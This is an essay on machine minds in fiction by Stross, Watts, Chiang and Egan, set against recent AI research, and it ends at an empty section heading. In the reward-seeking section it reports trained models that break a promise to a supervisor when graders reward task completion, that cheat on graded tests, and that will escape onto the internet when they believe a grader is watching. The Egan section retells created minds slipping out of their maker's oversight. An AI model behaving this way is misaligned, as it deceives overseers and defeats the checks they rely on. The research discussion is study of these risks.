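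In the novel, a ship travels to the outer edge of the solar system to meet an alien object that calls itself Rorschach. Rorschach talks with the crew in fluent English, which it learned by listening in on human communications. The ship's linguist eventually concludes that it is matching patterns without understanding what it says. The creatures living there are far more intelligent than the crew but have no conscious experience.

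Watts suggests that self-awareness takes up effort a mind could use to solve problems, so over a long enough time, evolution should favour minds without it. The ship's commander is a vampire, a predator that scientists have brought back from extinction, and he is quicker and less self-aware than the humans he leads.

Stross and Watts start from nearly the same idea, that consciousness is an accident of human evolution and intelligent machines can do without it. Stross infers that the machines will serve people, while Watts infers that people will lose out. An invented alien cannot show which of them is right, but *Blindsight* does expose a missing step in Stross's essay, because something without an inner life can still act very effectively against people's interests.

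In a post about why he does not write with AI, which oook.info quotes under 1 August 2026, Stross saw "no reason to credit LLMs [large language models] with sentience". He thought evolution explained the temptation to do so. An ape who finds lion droppings and notices that the gazelles have left the waterhole does well to assume there is a lion. People carry this habit over to language and expect a mind behind the sentences they read. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed the effect in the 1960s, when he built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated conversation.

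This is sound, within limits, and almost the same as the linguist's conclusion about Rorschach. Stross also claims that the models cannot connect their words to the real world, which is harder to defend now that they run programs, read the results and adjust what they do. If he is right that they are not sentient, his ethical objections do not apply to them and give nobody a reason to slow down.

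### Aims that nobody ordered

Stross's premise about buyers assumes, without defending it, that a machine will not have an unwanted motive unless somebody puts it there. This is true of cars, but engineers do not assemble a language model's behaviour from a list of features. In reinforcement learning, they let the model attempt a task many times, have a grader (often another program) score the attempts, and adjust the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more common.

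Stross describes human intelligence as a product of evolution, which kept whatever helped primates survive. His account suggests that a trained model should similarly reflect its training, which keeps whatever pleases the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for those marks in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even when its designers intend something else. This is difficult to detect because an obedient model and a reward-seeking one do the same thing as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. In an older example, a program earned rewards for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, but nobody could tell the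 difference until the coin was moved.

The researchers took two copies of one model and trained each a little further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred one way of writing a loop in computer code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often the first copy wrote loops in the first style, minus how often the second copy did. Rates of 80 and 20 percent would give a gap of 60 points in the graders' favour, and a model that sided with users would produce a negative number. The researchers did not state the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve them, or recognise a test and behave accordingly.

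They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more deferential to everyone.

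A second experiment put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. In the full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say graders reward finishing the task | Documents say graders reward honesty | Gap |
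|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents themselves seem to have made honesty more prominent, since both of the early snapshot's figures are well below its rate without them. The gaps are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages. The late snapshot's 87 percent was close to its ordinary rate.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that keeps its word only when it thinks doing so will earn a good score. This behavior appeared because it worked, not because engineers mistakenly copied a human weakness from a brain. Similarly, in the "vulnerability games" of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes for reward without being told to.

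Reward-seeking may also become more common as training becomes more varied. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, a skill that suits only one of them gets practice on one percent of the attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader wants gets practice on all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Buyers want versatile machines, and developers use varied training to make them versatile. In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread during training, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They argue that developers need to find the pressures behind unwanted traits to treat the cause.

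A defender of Stross could fairly reply that a liking for high marks is a limited kind of will. It includes no wish for freedom, and one experiment suggests that it can be confined to graded tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who in August 2026 deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find. The resulting model readily cheated on anything that resembled a graded test. Elsewhere it behaved like the ordinary model, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do both when a prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was in plain view.

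Stross's bad housekeeper watches television all day, and its owner sends it back to the shop. A reward-seeking housekeeper would clean only the rooms that its owner inspects. Customers can only reject faults they can see, so the market that was supposed to keep private motives out would do little against this one. Safety training may not remove it either. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting a reward-seeker may only teach it what graders want in that situation, though they have not shown that this happens. The first problem in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* is whether such models are harder to correct. The paper describes the most worrying case as a model that pleases its overseers now in order to get something else later.

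Training can also give models good traits. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at beneficial traits, improved behaviour well beyond the situations it covered, and that the gains survived attempts to undermine them. Companies may be able to produce the kind of servant Stross says people want this way, but they will have to train for it and then find a way to check the result, since a model that behaves well only to pass a test will pass it too.

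## Chiang's argument that a mind has to be raised

Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is a novella that follows a few software animals and their owners for more than a decade. In the story, the abilities buyers want in a machine come only from years of living among people, so buyers can't have them without a person attached. Charles Stross, by contrast, thought buyers could have the abilities alone. *The long, slow A.I* (2010), a review on the blog No Fear of the Future, contrasted the novella with the usual AI story of processing power plus mumbo-jumbo, and described Chiang's subject as "the banality of artificial intelligence and the tedium of child-rearing".

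### Pets that know nothing

The animals are digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world called Data Earth. A company named Blue Gamma breeds them as pets, selecting for charm and teachability and dropping any line that turns resentful. A new digient knows practically nothing and needs a few months to learn to see and move its limbs. Blue Gamma runs this stage at high speed, so it takes about a week. The company then slows the digients to real time, because they have to learn language and social behaviour from people. It hires Ana Alvarado, who worked at a zoo until it closed, to train them.

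The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested something similar in 1950, in a passage that appears on the book's back cover and that T. S. Miller quotes in a review of the novella for Strange Horizons. Turing wrote that people could begin building an intelligent machine by starting with an abstract activity such as chess, or by giving the machine good sense organs and teaching it English as they would teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both.

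In the same paper, Turing proposed the child machine as a way to save labour. He estimated that sixty people programming at his own rate would need about fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. A child's mind might be simple enough to program easily, and it could then be taught the rest. He assumed, as a first approximation, that the teaching would take about as much work as it does for a human child. Ana comes to believe that teaching a mind can never take less work than that.

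Blue Gamma sells a hundred thousand digients in its first year. But the digients become more demanding as they grow, and owners begin to suspend them, which stops the program without deleting it. The company breeds a new line that will stay docile forever, but few people want it, and Blue Gamma closes. A LessWrong post, *link fiction ted chiang the lifecycle of software objects*, mentions that a real AI project, OpenCog, also once planned to build virtual pets.

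Ana adopts Jax, a digient who looks like a small copper robot. Derek Brooks, the animator who designed the digients' faces, takes two pandas, Marco and Polo. The owners pay for reading lessons and argue about homework. Then Data Earth merges into a newer platform that cannot run the digients, and about twenty remaining owners keep theirs running in a private, almost empty copy of the old world. Rewriting the digients' software for the new platform would cost more than the owners can raise. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, treats these ordinary days as the center of the novella, because they slowly build knowledge and friendship after the digients have lost their commercial appeal.

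### Leaving out the teachers

Other people in the story try a faster method. Researchers at an AI institute obtain copies of digients who can read, put them on private islands with libraries of text and software, and run the islands at high speed, hoping a civilisation will develop. For a while the digients keep attending their lessons out of habit. Then they turn every object into a toy, lose the skills they had and wander in loose troops. After the researchers add incentives and hardships, a few later populations keep their skills, but none invents much.

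The researchers blame the digients' genome, but Derek thinks the researchers are at fault because minds need other minds to develop. He points out that children in orphanages do not thrive on indifferent attention.

A rival company succeeds in part with Sophonce, a breed that can learn from tutoring software for weeks without companionship. To create it, the designers have to favour asocial and obsessive personalities. Sophonce digients beat other digients at mathematics tests. One of them, Drayta, is so good at puzzles that players of online games carry copies of him, but all he says to Jax is that he wants to solve puzzles.

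Another, Andro, makes an excellent personal assistant to Bryce Talbot, the man who trained him. When Talbot gives copies of Andro to a software company, the copies refuse to work for anyone else. The company disguises each new owner with Talbot's face and voice, but this fools the copies for only a couple of hours. The company then hires Talbot to retrain earlier saved versions. After several years he raises an Andro who will work for anybody, and the company sells hundreds of thousands of copies.

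By then even Sophonce's admirers accept that somebody must spend time with the digients. A company called Polytope offers Ana a job training them if she agrees to wear a drug patch that will make her love them.

Chiang invented these results, so they are not evidence, but they make his position precise. He accepts that software can learn quickly on its own, but claims that what it learns this way is narrow.

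### What "incompressible" means

Ana also asks Exponential Appliances, a maker of household robots, to pay for the rewriting. Its researchers want a superhuman intellect with no body and no emotions. One of them, Jeremy Brauer, used to own a copy of Jax but gave it up after a year because it would take forever before it could do useful work. His colleague Frank Pearson objects that so much attention has taught the digients to think of themselves as persons. He tells Ana that Exponential wants "superintelligent products" and that she is offering employees.

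Ana decides that nobody can ever give Exponential what it wants. She thinks everything that makes a person more useful than a database came from experience. Teaching the common sense that someone gains over twenty years will take just as long, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

The phrase comes from a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded separately in the 1960s. It measures a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 by repeating "01" half a million times. A short program can also calculate a million digits of pi. For the results of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than a list of the results. A string is incompressible when no program that prints it is shorter than the string itself.

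For every length n, at least one string of n binary digits has no description shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of that length, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings that could serve as descriptions, which is one too few to give each its own. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself.

Applied to a life, the claim is that no summary of twenty years could replace living through them. But a life is much less random than a series of coin tosses. A dropped cup falls every time, so a child doesn't need to remember each one. Adults have forgotten nearly all the hours they have lived through and still have their common sense, so whatever they kept must be far smaller than a full record.

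The definition is also about length, while Ana is talking about time. A computer can copy an incompressible file of a million digits in an instant. Her argument depends on the claim that a mind can reach a certain state only by passing through all the earlier ones. The physicist Charles Bennett defined a quantity closer to this, called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. An adult mind might have quite a short description, and it might still be impossible to skip any of the steps needed to produce the mind from it.

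This is the better version of Ana's argument, but it doesn't imply how long the work takes, since a faster computer does the same work sooner. To conclude that it takes twenty years, she has to add that the work involves other people, who live at the ordinary speed.

### Twenty years in half a day

Ana's figure of twenty years is too high by the rules of her own world, where digients hardly need to sleep. Some owners share theirs with people in other time zones, so somebody is always awake to play with them. Twenty years of 16-hour days is 116,800 hours, which would take a little over thirteen years at 24 hours a day.

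Running one digient faster would save much more. If "a few months" in a week means three months, Blue Gamma's nursery runs at about thirteen times normal speed, and twenty years would pass there in about eighteen months. But no person could hold a conversation with a digient running at that speed.

Ana could not shorten a digient's upbringing by running copies in parallel, even if each copy had its own teacher and lived at normal speed. Ten thousand copies would together accumulate 116,800 hours of experience in just under twelve hours, but each would have lived only half a day.

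The argument then depends on whether anyone can combine what separate copies learn. Chiang's digients cannot merge, but the neural networks behind current AI systems can do something very similar. Developers run copies of a network on thousands of processors, give each copy different examples, average the resulting adjustments and apply the average to every copy, so each one benefits from the others' examples.

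Pooling lessons among copies works well when the lessons don't depend on one another. Ten thousand copies could each learn the names of a hundred different objects in a morning, and the shared network would then know a million. Pooling works badly when each lesson depends on the one before, as in Ana's examples of having hopes fulfilled and dashed, and of learning how it feels to tell a lie and to be told one. No copy can learn in a morning how it feels when a hope fails after a year. A person has 7,300 nights in twenty years on which to take in one day before starting the next, whereas ten thousand copies that pooled their lessons every hour would get twelve such pauses in the same total waking time.

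So parallel experience can replace a continuous life for some purposes, though experiments would have to show how many. Copies could probably gather common sense about cups and doors separately, but they probably couldn't learn when to trust a particular person that way.

A buyer also might not care, because somebody has to live through the twenty years only once. If a company raised one excellent digient and sold 200,000 copies, roughly the least that "hundreds of thousands" can mean, the teaching would come to 35 minutes per copy. This is how the company that hired Talbot made its money, and Polytope plans a huge breeding programme to find the next Andro.

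Brauer objects that nobody knows in advance which digient to raise. Jax may have reached his limit already, and a breeder looking for a genius would have to raise generation after generation to find one. This is a serious practical problem, but a rich enough company could tackle it by raising many digients at once.

Ana's own objection is moral. Each copy would remember seeing the world for the first time, and each would deserve some respect, which Exponential is not in a position to give. Copying saves the company from teaching each mind separately, but in her view it also increases the number of people to whom the company owes something.

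### A child's mistakes

Miller enjoyed the novella's ethical debates but did not believe its central claim. Miller questioned why software should make the same mistakes in grammar and vocabulary as a human child, as when Jax calls a triangle a "tringle". Miller thought a program could surely check itself against a built-in dictionary, or have a memory stable enough to retain the right word after hearing it. Miller also saw no reason why a digient should learn at a constant rate, and found it "curiously hidebound" to suppose that a machine would need face-to-face teaching to surpass people at anything.

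Miller's best explanation for the mistakes was that they are endearing and make it easy for readers to think of digients as children. Miller therefore preferred to read the book as a fantasy about programs with feelings. In the novella, Blue Gamma would have a reason to leave the mistakes in, since the company breeds digients to please customers, but that doesn't show that learning to speak must be slow.

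Ana bases her argument on children and apes, whose brains have to learn everything from their own senses at the speed of their own bodies. If some of that slowness comes from their brains rather than from learning itself, digients don't have to learn as slowly.

In the interview *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang said that his science fiction dramatises philosophical thought experiments and does not try to predict technology. It would therefore be unfair to hold it against the novella that nobody sells digients. But Ana's claim covers any attempt to create common sense, and companies have since tried to create it in a very different way.

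### Systems that learned by reading

Large language models learn mostly from text. A training program shows the model a passage, has it predict the next word and adjusts it according to how wrong the prediction was. This resembles the researchers' islands, which had libraries and ran at high speed but had no teachers. The main difference is that the program corrects a language model at every word, while the digients were free to wander off and play.

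Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for all of Ana's 116,800 hours would get through about 1.75 billion words, so it would take more than six thousand such people to read as much. This partly supports Ana, because the models needed far more material than a child does. But they did not need twenty years, and no one had to sit with them during training.

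Ana thinks Exponential's researchers will wait forever for the disembodied genius they dream of. Lolly, the digient who learns to write code after years of schooling, turns out to be an ordinary beginner. Ana's prediction is now out of date, because in November 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude, working with a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet, as The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* observed the same month. Ana puts "fluency at navigating the real world" first among the things that experience teaches, so robots are a better test of her view than mathematics is.

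In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, after which they could save instructions for themselves. They then worked in rooms with a new layout and new lighting.

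OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the nine models, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It completed every task with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. The models had trouble grasping objects. Whenever one put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a dish that the models knew was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

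The 61 successes came after only five practice runs, which is strong evidence against the idea that a machine must live for years before it can act sensibly in a room. The failures fit Ana's view much better. Writers rarely explain how hard to squeeze a plate, because every reader learned it as a small child. A system that learned from writing would therefore be weakest at this.

Even so, robots that did learn from bodily experience have not done better overall. Usually, a person operates the robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times, and a model is then trained on the recordings, an interviewee told Scientific American. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without such training, succeeded 74.8 percent of the time in a simulated test by Nvidia researchers, compared with 51 percent for the best specialised robot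 model on the test's leaderboard. Astra's successes were slow and expensive, at about $36 each, while the specialised models respond in thousandths of a second.

An experiment in a real kitchen had a similar result. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how Stanford and Caltech researchers let GPT-6 Astra direct a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall in a kitchen it had never seen. Somebody asked it to fetch some forgotten medicine, without saying where it was, and to throw away a bad carton. The robot searched its stored pictures, opened the right drawer, handed over the pills and then dealt with the carton. Astra chose among five ready-made skills, such as grasping, and a laptop worked out how the arm should move. The researchers have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, with long pauses for reasoning, and the robot's finger motors overheat. But it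 is common sense that people keep pills in drawers, and Astra learned this without growing up in a house.

Some of what is missing may be better controls rather than experience. Laurente-Ticong also describes tests in which a language model had to make robot arms stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five attempts out of ten. When the researchers let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in ten out of ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four.

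Pooled experience also helps. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on chores such as folding towels and making beds in thirty unfamiliar homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they finished 56 percent of the trials when Figure had first trained them on a large set of recorded human behaviour, and 9 percent when it had not, with the training otherwise the same. Ana thinks that experience is the only teacher. If she means that the experience has to be one's own, the recordings of human behaviour should have made no difference.

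Roboticists still disagree about how far this will go. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could both reason and control a robot well, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks such models are too slow to cope with sudden changes. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that human workers learn easily on the job and can spend hours rebuilding an engine, and that nobody has yet given robots this flexibility, which is the ability Ana most admires in Jax. If anything turns out to require continuous experience, this kind of learning is a good candidate.

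### Chiang's reply

Chiang does not accept language models as counterexamples because he does not believe they think. In the 2025 interview with Crockett, he said that people used to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard, then the most complicated machine they had built, and now compare it to a computer. He said a language model is "not engaged in reasoning any more than a telephone switchboard was", but people find it much easier to imagine that it is because it can imitate conversation.

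He has also called such a model a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of an image's detail. In the same way, he said, a language model keeps a low-resolution version of what people have written and rephrases it, like somebody who has read an answer without understanding it. Adding a calculator or a search engine would not help much, since an unreliable program would still control the reliable tools.

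The comparison with the switchboard no longer works as an argument about reasoning, because models, unlike switchboards, have proved theorems. The point about tools can also be answered when a model writes its proof in a form that a computer can check. The checker can reject every faulty step, so the verdict doesn't depend on the unreliable model.

Chiang's JPEG comparison suggests how Ana could be wrong. A photograph that can't be compressed without loss may still compress a great deal if some blurring is acceptable. People have been writing down what they learned from life for thousands of years, and a model that keeps the gist of that writing might have most of the common sense without having a childhood.

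Chiang has a stronger argument about feeling. He told Crockett that a printer can produce bumper stickers that read "Baby don't hurt me", but that this is no reason to think it feels pain. A later model that prints them faster, in bold red capitals, is a better printer but no closer to feeling anything. The argument applies to any machine that learned to talk from human writing. That writing is full of pain and hope, so the machine would produce sentences about them whether or not it felt any. Its words are therefore poor evidence either way, and its growing ability is not evidence either.

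Chiang makes a similar point about preferences. A woodworker may love a set of chisels and keep them sharp, but a chisel does not want to be sharp, and a woodworker who neglects it harms only the work. Respecting colleagues, by contrast, means weighing what they want against what you want. Chiang said that AI systems have no preferences and will have none in the foreseeable future. This is less certain now that researchers have found models pursuing whatever they predict a grader will reward. But pursuing a score is not obviously a preference in his sense, which requires someone who could be wronged.

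Jax is clearly more than a tool. When Ana spends her days training other digients, he asks for a job so that he can pay her to play with him.

Chiang's argument about language models weakens Ana's. She thinks no one can build something that responds like a person without owing it what a person is owed. If current systems feel nothing and want nothing, yet can write programs and do other useful work, then companies have built roughly what she thinks is impossible. The more convincing the argument that these systems have no feelings or wants, the weaker the argument that a useful mind must have had experiences of its own. Chiang could reply that the experience behind a language model is real but belongs to the people who wrote the text. That would preserve the idea that minds can learn only from experience, but it would also let Exponential buy the results of that experience without owing anything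 to the system that learned from it.

The remaining part of Ana's claim is more about values than skills. Crockett raised the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that people might pass their values on to AI systems as they do to children, by caring for them. Chiang found this philosophically interesting, but said that teaching a child to treat others well means asking the child to imagine what another person would feel, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could do that. This teaching doesn't always work with children either, since, as Chiang said, the executives of ExxonMobil had almost certainly been taught to treat others well.

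Chiang is just as cautious about what a good upbringing achieves. Binary Desire, a maker of sex dolls, offers to pay for rewriting the digients' software in exchange for copies it can alter to fall in love with its customers. Marco is willing. Derek tells him it would be wrong for a company to decide what he likes, and Marco answers that Blue Gamma made him like everything he likes now. Ana would respect a digient's choice to accept such an offer only after he had held a job and been in love, so she treats experience as necessary for consent as well as for common sense.

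Derek has spent years teaching Marco to think for himself, but he begins to wonder whether he is holding Marco to a human standard that doesn't fit. He also wants to spare Ana from Polytope's patch, and he signs the contract without telling her. Jax will now be able to see his friends again, which Ana had wanted more than anything, but she is left thinking about how people may use Marco without his realising it.

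## Egan's partial copies and bred minds

In Chiang's novella, researchers run digients at high speed on private islands and add hardships when little happens, but they never get far. Two years earlier, the Australian novelist Greg Egan had imagined a similar experiment that succeeds. In his short story *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a billionaire less scrupulous than Chiang's researchers breeds conscious software by letting most of it die. In Egan's novel *Zendegi*, published the same year as Chiang's novella, a computer scientist copies part of a dying man's mind and then has to decide what she has made.

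### Breeding by famine

Daniel Cliff made his first billion from a social networking site for children under four. He now owns a new kind of processor, a crystal five centimetres square that computes with light and costs several hundred million dollars. He offers the use of it to Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation. She first objects on technical grounds, telling him that AI is "a maze, not a highway", so speed alone leads nowhere, and that her own lack of insight is holding her back. Daniel replies that evolution had no insight either and still produced consciousness. He thinks a fast computer and a breeder who knows what he wants could do it in far less than three billion years.

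Her second answer is moral. Evolution works through failure and death, and she asks what right anybody has to inflict that. Daniel points out that she is glad to exist, whatever her ancestors went through. She agrees, but says that nobody inflicted their suffering on purpose, and that people could not have come to exist any other way. Daniel can't use either excuse, because he would be choosing the suffering and she believes there is a slower way that avoids it.

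Daniel resorts to arguing that if he doesn't build AI, somebody worse will, which resembles Vernor Vinge's argument against banning it. "This is a race to decide between Godhood and enslavement", he says. Dehghani asks how his project's existence would stop a rival from finishing theirs. His answer has to be that the first to succeed will be unstoppable, which assumes a hard takeoff. If the winner gains only a modest lead, all the deaths achieve very little. Daniel also promises to select for creatures that are happy and grateful to their creator. Dehghani warns him that he may have to choose between greatness and gratitude, then leaves. She would rather "spend a thousand years and get it right" than succeed in ten by his methods.

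Daniel hires Lucien Crace instead, who made his name with a website that finds scientific excuses for eating badly. Their creatures, the Phites, look like crabs and live in a simulated world called Sapphire. Their bodies are made of beads that they can rearrange, so one Phite can open up another, see how it breathes and copy the mechanism.

At first Daniel only chooses among them. When two groups on a bleak plateau become especially good at stealing each other's improvements, he keeps those few thousand and erases ten million others. When progress towards language stalls, he and Lucien blight the crops and offer new food that takes planning to obtain. Group after group starves, and mutated cousins replace them. Hundreds of millions of tribes die this way over some months. Daniel tells himself that their suffering is shallow, like the reflex that pulls a hand out of a flame.

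Then the Phites begin to talk. Daniel finds grief in a list of their topics and orders an end to death. He has no room for a growing population of immortals, so he ends birth too, and couples go on trying to shape children out of beads that no longer come alive. Since he can't breed the Phites for loyalty any more, he breeds their ideas. Software called the Thought Police spreads mathematics and suppresses laments for the old life. Daniel keeps the Phites a little hungry so that they go on inventing things.

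Daniel believes he has behaved decently, because he stopped the killing as soon as he was sure the Phites were conscious. But a Phite must have mourned its child before it had a word for mourning, and some of the dead whom the first speakers grieve for died in his famines. He had no test for consciousness, and whenever he was in doubt, he chose the answer that let him carry on. Anyone who breeds minds from nothing would have this problem, because the process passes through every degree of awareness, and the breeder may learn too late which degree mattered.

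A defender of Daniel could say that an endless future for the survivors outweighs all of it. Primo, the first Phite to guess that his world is a computer, gives the best reply. Daniel visits him, turns a cooking pot into a flower and a fire to prove who he is, and asks for help in a coming war. Primo points out that the Phites' lives would have been easier if Daniel had waited for a big enough machine, and that Daniel's grandchildren could have taken over if nobody could build one in his lifetime. The Phites could have had their happy future without the hurry, which Daniel needed because he wanted to win his war and live for ever.

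By then Daniel is losing control of the Phites. They have learned to improve their own brains, and those who do so adopt a language that a dozen extra linguists cannot decipher in six months. He manipulates the others into staying as they are, so that they can translate. Then he gives the Phites laboratory equipment in the real world, which they reach through a black monolith on their moon, so that they can design a bigger computer, have children again and eventually make him immortal. In less than a day they progress from joining atoms to physics no human knows. They create a small separate universe, pull the crystals into it and leave. The blast burns Daniel over sixty percent of his body, and his staff can't tell whether the Phites will survive until the first starlight.

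Egan invented the Phites' escape, so it proves nothing about real machines, but Daniel's mistake is believable. He needed the Phites to understand things he could not, and once they did, he could no longer check what they were doing.

The escape is also smaller than Daniel had imagined. Lucien guesses that the Phites, who think millions of times faster than people, were forty or fifty years ahead of human physics. He resigns and laughs at the idea of a war between gods, which he never believed in but went along with for the salary. Daniel, drugged for the pain, begins planning a universe of his own. He will need workers for it, because "someone has to carry the load."

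Egan said something similar the following year in an interview quoted in io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*. He was neither disappointed nor surprised that AI had not arrived. He hoped that when researchers did make progress, they would "proceed slowly and carefully", because the work could cause a great deal of suffering. Humans evolved through hundreds of millions of years of animals tearing each other's throats out, and he thought it would be extremely hard to make a new kind of intelligence that was happy with its place in the world.

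Going slowly would not have been enough to save the Phites, because Daniel could not tell when they began to suffer, but it would have given him time to look for a way to tell. Training a neural network is unlike Sapphire in most ways, because developers adjust one network repeatedly and do not starve a population. But nobody knows how to tell whether anything in that process is bad for the network either.

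Egan told the same interviewer that the conscious software in his fiction was usually a direct copy of a human mind. A copy already has a language and memories of a childhood, so nobody has to starve to produce it. An incomplete copy has its own dangers, though.

### Copying part of a father

Early in *Zendegi*, the Australian journalist Martin Seymour botches the conversion of his record collection to digital files. Letson (2010), in *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, saw the novel's theme in this scene. A fellow traveller explains to Martin why automatic conversion produces bad copies, and warns that people who gaze at the wonders ahead and forget where they are standing will fall flat on their faces. According to Strange Horizons, the traveller also says that patience could preserve everything, but nobody really has it. Egan then tells a story about people who copy a man the way Martin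 copied his records.

In Egan's *Zendegi*, Nasim Golestani, an Iranian computer scientist in exile in the United States, is working in 2012 on the Human Connectome Project, an effort to map the brain's wiring. She starts with zebra finches, using thousands of brain scans to simulate the pathways that control singing, and connects the simulation to a software version of a bird's voice box. The early versions babble like chicks. In a scene on the novel's web page, she plays the latest one aloud and hears the structure of an adult's song. The simulated brain waves do not match those of any particular finch, but their statistics fall within the normal range for finches. The result gives her the eerie feeling of having stitched something together from corpses.

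Congress then refuses to fund the project. After an uprising brings down the Iranian regime, Nasim goes home, and by 2027 she is running the technical side of Zendegi, a virtual-reality gaming platform whose name is Persian for "life". Zendegi has strong competitors, and its computer-controlled characters, the Proxies, are limited. As Logos Con Carne's *Egan* (2022) explains, they follow scripts, and a player who does something unexpected throws them off. A revived Connectome Project has published a map of the human brain, compiled from scans of thousands of organ donors' brains and intended to help doctors recognise disease. Nasim tries to use the map as she used the finches, to make Proxies that can respond sensibly to situations nobody planned for.

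Nasim's map is averaged over thousands of strangers, so it doesn't describe any one person. Her next step is side-loading, which means training a partial software copy of a person from brain recordings instead of copying the whole brain. Ashkan Azimi, captain of the national football team, lies in an MRI scanner and replays matches in his head. Nasim adjusts the general model until it reproduces his brain activity, and the resulting Proxy moves like him. It has none of his personality, partly because his contract forbids that and partly because the method could not have captured it. Side-loading also needs less computing power than uploading would, according to a review for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand. Virtual Azimi, which lets fans play alongside their hero, is a great success.

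Martin has settled in Tehran and has a six-year-old son, Javeed, who is terrified of being abandoned. After his wife, Mahnoosh, dies in a car accident, Martin learns that he has terminal cancer. Even his closest friends in Iran hold values he does not share, and he wants to pass his own on to Javeed. He asks Nasim, a relative of his wife, to make a Proxy that can go on talking to Javeed inside Zendegi. She scans him while showing him images and prompting his memories, then uses the scans to train a copy, as she did with Azimi's.

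When the copy seems ready, Martin tests it by entering Zendegi disguised as Javeed and deliberately misbehaving. The Proxy, believing it is talking to its son, overreacts so badly that Martin is appalled and decides it isn't fit for the job. After his death Nasim reconsiders the whole project, and the novel ends with the sentence "If you want to make it human, make it whole."

A footballer's skill is fairly self-contained and can be observed and copied, but a father's anger depends on what restrains it, such as noticing a child's face or remembering being six. If the scans capture the anger but miss some of the restraint, the copy is a worse father than either Martin or the average donor.

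But the last line goes further than the evidence in the story. After one bad reaction in one test, an engineer would normally collect more data. People who lose part of the brain to a stroke are still human. Virtual Azimi is a much smaller fragment than Virtual Martin, yet only some clerics and activists are troubled by it for long. One reviewer complained that the rule was both too restrictive and too vague, and it does leave open how much would count as whole.

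Nasim's better reason for stopping is that she doesn't know what further attempts would produce. The Cis-Humanist League, an activist group in the novel, objects to conscious software that has no control over its own life. She is sure that Virtual Azimi is not conscious, but unsure about Virtual Martin. If the next version is still crude, it will fail Javeed, but a version good enough to be a father may also be a person, confined to a game and existing only to look after a child. She still regards uploading a complete person as a noble goal, but she gives up the attempt "to squeeze some abridged, mutilated person through the first available aperture".

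The word "abridged" recalls a joke in the same book, in which a minor character plans software that will shorten long novels by cutting whatever readers would forget anyway, so that they can feel as "Prousty" in two hours as they would have in eight. The New Zealand reviewer thought the novel worked best as the story of Martin's desperation and less well when it explored the ethics of Proxies. That seems a little harsh, because the desperation makes the ethical mistake understandable.

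### The Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project

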